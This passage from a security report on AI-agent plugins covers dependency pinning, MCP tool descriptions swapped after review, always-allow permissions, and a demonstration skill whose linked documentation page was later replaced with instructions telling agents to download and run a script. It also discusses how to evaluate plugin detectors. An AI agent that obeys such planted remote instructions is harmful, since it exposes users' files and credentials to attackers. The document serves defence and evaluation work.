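Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. These fixes are better evidence that the flaw was real than AIR's description alone. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the reports appeared. GitHub pointed out that its own platform rejects the ambiguous names, but Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI and does not plan to repair it, so existing installations remain exposed. A marketplace can't solve the problem by itself, because the agent resolves the identifier on the user's machine.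 The comparison has to happen after the download and use the code the agent is about to load.

### Dependencies

Many plugins load packages that are not in their folder. A plugin's author can pin a package to an exact version or name it without one, in which case the installer usually picks the newest. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their 6,309 listings declared a dependency, and 2,830 of those (99%) left at least one unpinned. In 75 listings, a dependency came from a host that someone else could plausibly take over. A listing can therefore become harmful without any action by its author.

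Pinning locks in the chosen package, even when it is the wrong one. The researchers checked whether each named dependency existed, but not whether it was the one the author meant. If an author misspells a name and an attacker has registered the misspelling, an exact version number pins the attacker's package.

Pinning a plugin to one release may also leave its dependencies unpinned. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server in the lab of the security vendor Corelight. Its configuration specified one release and nobody edited it, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

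The cause was the launcher, the program that started the server. For one server, the developers had supplied a lockfile with hashes, but the launcher ignored it and used the looser list of declared dependencies. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded about 60 packages from PyPI again. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored environment. The store still held 19 builds of the same release, even though a hash of the configuration would have matched at every start.

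The changes in Corelight's laboratory may all have been routine, but they still gave an attacker a way in. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, and frequent rebuilds raise the chance of fetching it during that time. The servers on this workstation also made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a hijacked package would have run with access to those systems.

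Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built its image. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, so the proportion may not apply to MCP servers in general.

To test a stricter method, the company installed five servers once from lockfiles with hashes, started them directly instead of through the launcher, and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list each time. This shows that freezing works, at least for packages that an installer handles. It doesn't cover code that a script or package downloads while running, because that code never appears in the lockfile.

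Freezing also stops security fixes. On one of the frozen servers, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some were relevant to security. Someone therefore has to look for known vulnerabilities and approve new versions. James Lagermann, who led the work at Corelight, says the servers he maintains are checked every night and updated the next morning if the check finds a problem.

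SkillFortify automates part of the selection. It searches for a combination of versions that satisfies both the packages' requirements and a limit on each skill's capabilities, then writes the result to its lockfile. Bhardwaj reports a median time of 27 milliseconds for a network of 1,000 components, so computing time is no reason to put off an update. The limit on capabilities still depends on the static analysis, which may miss what a package assembles at run time.

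### Tool descriptions and the server behind them

The model uses a tool's description and schema to decide when to call the tool and what to send it. An MCP server can supply a harmless description during review and later replace it with a different one, which may contain instructions for the model.

To detect this, the harness can store the text that the user approved and compare it with what the server sends each time. If anything differs, the harness should withhold the tool, show the user the difference and ask again. The comparison has to include the schema, because a new argument can change what the model sends even if the description stays the same. For example, the report server could add a "background" argument, which the model might fill with the rest of the conversation. The harness should also compare the hints about whether a tool only reads or makes destructive changes, since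 some harnesses may use them to decide when to ask the user for approval.

Developers often reword descriptions for clarity, and users who are asked to approve many trivial changes will start to approve them without reading. An organisation can reduce these requests by having one reviewer approve each new description for everyone.

The comparison doesn't cover a tool's results, which may contain instructions, or the code that runs when the model calls the tool. A reviewer can pin that code if the server runs on the user's machine. But if the server runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can replace the code without changing any description, and the user has no copy of the code to hash.

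This arrangement is common, according to Ox Security, a vendor that analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found 67% of MCP servers running on infrastructure the publisher controls, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

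Ox also found that 82%, presumably of the servers it had judged malicious, were malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing versions would not have exposed these servers, because there was no clean version to compare against. A control for changed content has to follow a sound first review and can't replace one.

Even the server's address may outlast the organisation behind it. In an earlier study of 5,095 hostnames from three MCP registries, Ox found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the original server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. The user would see no certificate warning, since the buyer could obtain a valid certificate for the domain. A harness that still had the old tool descriptions might detect a difference, unless the buyer copied them.

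#### Approvals that cover later requests

Approvals of individual actions can become outdated too. Ox tested Claude Code, running the older Anthropic model Haiku 3.5, with a malicious MCP server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow the request. It then requested a type of file that often contains passwords and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behavior of an always-allow permission and that the model's ability to detect malicious content is not a security boundary.

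A newer model might refuse the second request, but the harness would still not prompt the user. The user had inspected one file name, but the permission also covered later ones. A rule limited to one file or folder would have kept the approval closer to what the user had checked. A permission that expires at the end of the session would help less, because the second request can follow the first within seconds.

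### Instructions fetched from an address

A demonstration in June 2026 showed how a plugin's behavior can change completely while its files stay the same. AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to create web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file, which was still in a public repository that September, and found no harmful command. The skill told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as authoritative, install anything that was missing and handle the setup without bothering the user. Hoppe notes that a conscientious author might write the same instructions for a new tool. The only false element was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

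At first, the address led to the genuine documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with around 36,000 stars on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tried, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

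AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Next Web could not confirm these figures and points out that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace. But the method doesn't depend on the figures. The scanners inspected the submitted files, which did not include the replacement page, so scanning the same files again the next day would have given the same result.

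#### Forbid, copy or distrust

A marketplace could forbid skills that send the agent elsewhere for instructions, but this rule is hard to apply to prose. The links in AIR's skill were in an ordinary list of documentation, and a reviewer had to connect that list with the setup steps at the start of the file to see that the agent would install whatever the page recommended. A list of permitted domains is easier to check, and one that included only Google's domain for Stitch would have blocked AIR's page. The list would not help if an attacker took over a page on a permitted domain, or if the domain hosted material from many people.

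A second option is to copy the instructions into the plugin's folder during the review. The agent then reads the copy, and the folder's hash covers it. If the reviewers had done this with AIR's skill, agents would have kept following the genuine Stitch documentation after the swap. The copy goes out of date, so the author has to submit a new version when the tool changes. The hash also doesn't cover pages the copy links to, and if the copy tells the agent to install the latest version of a package, that package can still change after the review.

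When a task needs the current text of a page, the harness can treat the page as untrusted data, which the agent may use for facts but not follow as instructions. Origin tracking, described in the previous section, is one way to enforce this. The agent could then learn from the page which function to call, but it would need the user's approval before following an instruction there to run a script.

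This third option is weak in cases like AIR's skill. The skill's openly stated behavior included installing a software kit, so a user asked to approve the installation would probably have agreed. A page can also do harm just by giving false information, such as the name of an attacker's package. An action check is still a useful fallback, because it can limit which servers the installation contacts and which files it reads, regardless of what the page recommended.

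Copying remote instructions into local files is the better default when they rarely change, because a reviewer can then read them and a hash can cover them. Hashing the remote page would offer similar protection, but ordinary pages change for trivial reasons, so the harness would often refuse a page over a harmless change. Hashing works better for a file that the publisher keeps under a fixed version number.

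### Withdrawing an approval

If an approved version turns out to be malicious, pinning keeps it in use. The harness loads it again because its hash still matches, whereas automatic updates might have replaced it with a clean version.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity's report. This stopped new installations from those sources, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that people who already had the skills must delete them by hand. Zenity adds that copies may survive in other repositories and in skill catalogues. If the malicious program has run, deleting the skill isn't enough, because the attacker may already have the credentials. Zenity advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised, and replacing any accessible credentials unless the owner can rule out that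 the program ran.

A harness could reduce the delay by checking a list of withdrawn hashes before it loads a plugin. An attacker can get around such a list by changing one character and republishing the skill, so the list would also need to cover publishers and server addresses. But if someone has hijacked an honest maintainer's repository, blocking the publisher also blocks the earlier clean versions.

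An organisation can find the affected machines more easily if it stored hashes of its skill archives at installation and kept its network logs. Zenity published hashes of the malicious skill archives and the addresses that the program contacted, so the organisation can check its records for both. The logs are useful even when no hash matches, because an agent may have followed the malicious setup instructions from a copy that the organisation never recorded.

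## Measuring how well a detector works

Developers of plugin detectors usually publish a detection rate, which is the share of bad plugins in a test set that were flagged. To judge that rate, a marketplace needs to know what the testers counted as bad, how often the detector flags harmless plugins, and how common bad plugins are among those the detector will scan.

### What the testers labelled

A test set comes with labels, the answers that the testers treat as correct. A positive label may mean that the plugin's author intended harm, that the plugin exceeded its declaration, or that it did more than the user's task required. Liu and colleagues called a skill malicious only if its implementation indicated intentional abuse rather than a bug. By that standard, an upload that the author forgot to declare is a scope violation but not a positive case. Wu and colleagues labelled behaviour that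 went beyond what the task required, so their labels depend on the user's request.

Pandey and colleagues gave each of their 6,309 listings a verdict on the evidence of malicious intent. They also gave each listing an exposure level based on how far its capabilities reach, taking into account features such as autonomy and memory.

| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
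| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and only 315 had a suspicious or malicious one. A detector that looks for malicious intent would pass about four out of five of these listings, and its testers would count those passes as correct.

The researchers read 140 randomly chosen listings labeled benign in full and found no missed threats, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of listings labeled benign are threats. Only about 31 of the 140 would have had high or critical exposure, so the upper limit for that group alone is about 9%.

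Scope violations are distinct from both malice and high exposure. A deployment tool can have critical exposure and stay within its scope if it declares its broad access, while a text formatter that makes one undeclared file write exceeds its scope even though its exposure is low. A detector's detection rate for malice or exposure is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds scope violations.

### How many alarms are true

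In Ji and colleagues' sandbox tests, SkillDetonate flagged 97% of synthetic malicious skills and 2% of benign ones. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* called the 2% rate "low enough for a gate that runs once at install". Whether it is low enough depends on what share of the scanned skills are malicious.

Let *p* be the share of plugins that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless plugins that the detector flags. The precision, or share of alarms that are true, is

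*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies SkillDetonate's rates to 10,000 plugins at two published levels of malice.

| | 5.4% malicious | 0.16% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious plugins | 540 | 16 |
| True alarms | 524 | 15 |
| False alarms | 189 | 200 |
| Precision | about 73% | about 7% |

When about 2% of plugins are malicious, the detector raises as many false alarms as true ones. Below that rate, most of its alarms are false, even though it misses almost no malicious plugins.

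Both levels concern malice. The 5.4% comes from Pandey and colleagues' 338 suspicious or malicious verdicts, which are a model's scores. Counting only the 206 malicious verdicts lowers the level to 3.3% and precision to 62%. The 0.16% comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious. It is a lower bound because they ran only the skills that file analysis had marked as suspicious. Neither study measured how common scope violations are, so a marketplace that wants to detect them can't use these figures for the same calculation.

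SkillDetonate raised false alarms on three of 150 benign samples, a rate of 2%. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.4% to 5.7%. At the higher prevalence of malicious skills, precision could then range from 49% to 93%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the samples are three versions each of 50 skills and so are not independent.

Guo and colleagues measured false alarms more reliably, using 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub. The detectors they tested included Sentry Skill Scanner, which combines file rules with a language model in its full mode, and VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. The last two columns apply their measured rates to the shares of malicious skills given above.

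| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 5.4% | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 19% | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 92% | 26% |

Sentry's precision looked good in the test because about half of the test skills were malicious. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate may also be misleadingly low. The benign skills had passed ClawHub's own screening, which uses VirusTotal's results, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), so benign skills that VirusTotal flags were probably rarer in the test than among new submissions.

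At 153 seconds per skill, SkillDetonate would need 425 hours to check 10,000 plugins. If 0.16% are malicious, it would use about 27 hours of sandbox time and raise 13 false alarms for someone to review for each malicious plugin it found. A fast file scan could choose which plugins to run in the sandbox, but any malicious plugins the scan missed would never be run. If SkillsMetric, which detected 62% of Chen and colleagues' malicious skills, made the selection and the sandbox detected 97% of the malicious skills selected, together they would detect about 60%.

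### Why test sets are often too easy

Generated skills are easy to label because researchers choose which attack to insert. Bhardwaj built his malicious test skills from known attack patterns, and Guo and colleagues generated each of theirs for one of 108 combinations of attack vector, behavior and placement. The labels show which attacks a detector misses. Real malicious skills can contain several attacks, and those that Liu and colleagues confirmed had four vulnerabilities on average. Having several attacks can make a skill easier to detect. For example, a detector that catches each attack 60% of the time, independently of the others, would flag 97% of skills containing four attacks.

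How testers select attacks can favour one kind of detector. Guo and colleagues kept a generated skill only if the attack worked in a sandbox or, for planted instructions, if a model judged that the agent had obeyed or recognised them. Two reviewers checked 300 of the skills and agreed with every label. But the filter removes attacks that run only under conditions the sandbox doesn't provide, so a detector with a similar sandbox will score better on this set than in a marketplace.

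Benign samples affect the result just as much. If none of them starts a shell, a detector can flag every shell call and still raise no false alarms. On Pandey and colleagues' sample, the same detector would flag about half of all listings. Guo and colleagues used real benign skills, while SkillFortify used generated ones. They explain that scanners with a language model raise false alarms on benign skills that install helpers, run shell commands or request tokens for legitimate reasons.

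A test set of real attacks can also mislead, because a few campaigns can dominate it. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of Guo and colleagues' whole benchmark but 87.9% of the 703 skills they collected from public sources. Most of those 703 deliver malware, and VirusTotal detected 99.3% of these but only 9.1% of the 33 that steal credentials. Testing only on real skills would make VirusTotal look like one of the best detectors available.

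A detector trained on examples may also learn to recognise features of a particular campaign rather than of the attack itself. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, offers several ways to split the data into training and test sets. One assigns skills at random, another keeps structurally similar malicious skills in the same set, and a third reserves entire sources for the test set. A detector that does well only on the random split may have memorised training skills that have near-copies in the test set.

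This benchmark gives detectors only each skill's main instruction text, so a high score is no evidence that a detector can handle a script that assembles a command. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector tested on the same data, also reads only the Markdown and leaves behavior found solely in bundled code to other tools. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) has a similar gap, since 131 of its 139 obviously malicious skills, selected from a pool of 175,891, consist of a single instruction file.

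Most tests also use attackers who don't adapt to the detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted attacks cannot reproduce the disguises of a determined attacker. When Ji and colleagues disguised real malicious skills, the Cisco scanner's detection rate fell from 98.6% to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed between 84% and 91%. But these disguises target file scanners, so the results don't show how well SkillDetonate would work against an attacker who had studied its sandbox.

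### The missing benchmark

As of October 2026, no public benchmark appears to label scope violations caused by run-time content. *VIGIL* (2026) labels recorded runs in which an agent broke an obligation in a skill's documentation, such as a required order of steps, but it does not check runs against a list of permissions. It also excludes runs with ambiguous documentation or incomplete evidence, which a marketplace reviewer would still have to judge.

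*CatchBench* (2026) labels capabilities that an agent has but its task doesn't need. Its 1,187 records describe configurations before any run, so they contain no run-time content. The paper names two related datasets. AuthBench covers file permissions for 120 terminal tasks, and ToolPrivBench covers the choice between tools with different privileges. *AgentS4D* (2026) labels run-time cases by the asset or authorisation boundary at stake, and several of its categories concern least privilege. But it tests agents that work with a user's files and accounts, and does not compare a plugin with its manifest.

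*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) includes a skill that assembles an address at run time. The skill is presented as a tool for tidying up report notes, but its script would send the agent's authentication profile to that address. In the recorded run, the agent noticed the suspicious code and refused to execute it, so the record contains no network request. The paper's labels distinguish attacks that ran, were blocked or remained uncertain. A benchmark for scope violations would need the same distinction, because an upload that never took place is not a violation under Ge's definition, even if the skill is malicious.

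Testers could build such a benchmark from pairs like the report plugin and its variant that only prints the date. Both start an assembled command, but only the report plugin exceeds its declared permissions. Testers would label each run with the action, the missing privilege and the plugin responsible. A detector that flagged every assembled command would misclassify half of the plugins.

### When detectors disagree

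A marketplace without reliable labels might compare detectors with each other. Pandey and colleagues applied file analysis and a sandbox run to the same listings. The two methods agreed on only 11 of the 336 listings that either flagged for malicious intent. They agreed more often on risky exposure, but still on only 29% of the listings that either flagged. Both flagged 978 listings, file analysis alone flagged 1,653, and the sandbox alone flagged 708.

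The overlap cannot be used to estimate how many threats both methods missed, because the standard calculation assumes that the methods search independently for the same thing and raise no false alarms. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught twice. For malicious intent, this gives 303 × 44 / 11 = 1,212 listings, which would leave 876 that neither method flagged. But the manual reading of 140 benign listings implies a limit of about 125 missed threats.

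File analysis and the sandbox are suited to finding different kinds of exposure. File analysis found unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while the sandbox found them in one, because a single run may never load them. The sandbox found 730 listings in which harm spread beyond the component where it began, compared with 526 for file analysis.

Koc and colleagues ran VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static analyser on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub. SkillSpector is an NVIDIA tool that assesses a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. Of the 35,600 versions that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 versions, or 0.69% of the total. For any two scanners, the versions that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at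 most 0.082.

The conflict is somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, whereas the static analyser flagged under 7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static analyser did, their overlap would have been only 13%. It actually flagged 79% of those skills.

The scanners also look for different problems. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the 25,504 that ClawHub judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because ClawHub's automated verdicts use the scanners' results as input and almost all come from a language model. The researchers, who work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, acknowledge this. In their data, a skill's verdict is also a poor indicator of its privileges. SkillSpector's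 most common warning, about least privilege, appeared in 4,593 skills with a clean verdict and 5,047 with a suspicious one.

A detector can also give different verdicts when it scans the same listing twice. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same and about 14 changed. Most of the changes involved listings already close to a threshold, but two benign listings became flagged. They estimate that benign labels are about 98% consistent. If that holds for the whole sample, a second scan would newly flag around 120 of the 5,971 benign listings, compared with 338 flagged the first time. Repeating scans can reveal this inconsistency, but it can't show whether a consistent verdict is correct.

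### What a credible evaluation reports

- What a positive label means, who or what assigned it, and whether any tested detector influenced it.
- Detection and false-alarm rates with sample sizes and confidence intervals, including separate results for commands, instructions and settings created at run time.
- Precision at the share of bad plugins expected in the marketplace.
- How many benign samples legitimately use a shell, the network or credentials.
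- Results on unfamiliar sources and against attackers who know how the detector works.
- How often repeated scans give the same verdict, and how many plugins the detector could not analyse or run.
- Computing time, model tokens and reviewer time per plugin.
- For a detector that blocks actions, the share of legitimate tasks that it prevents users from completing.
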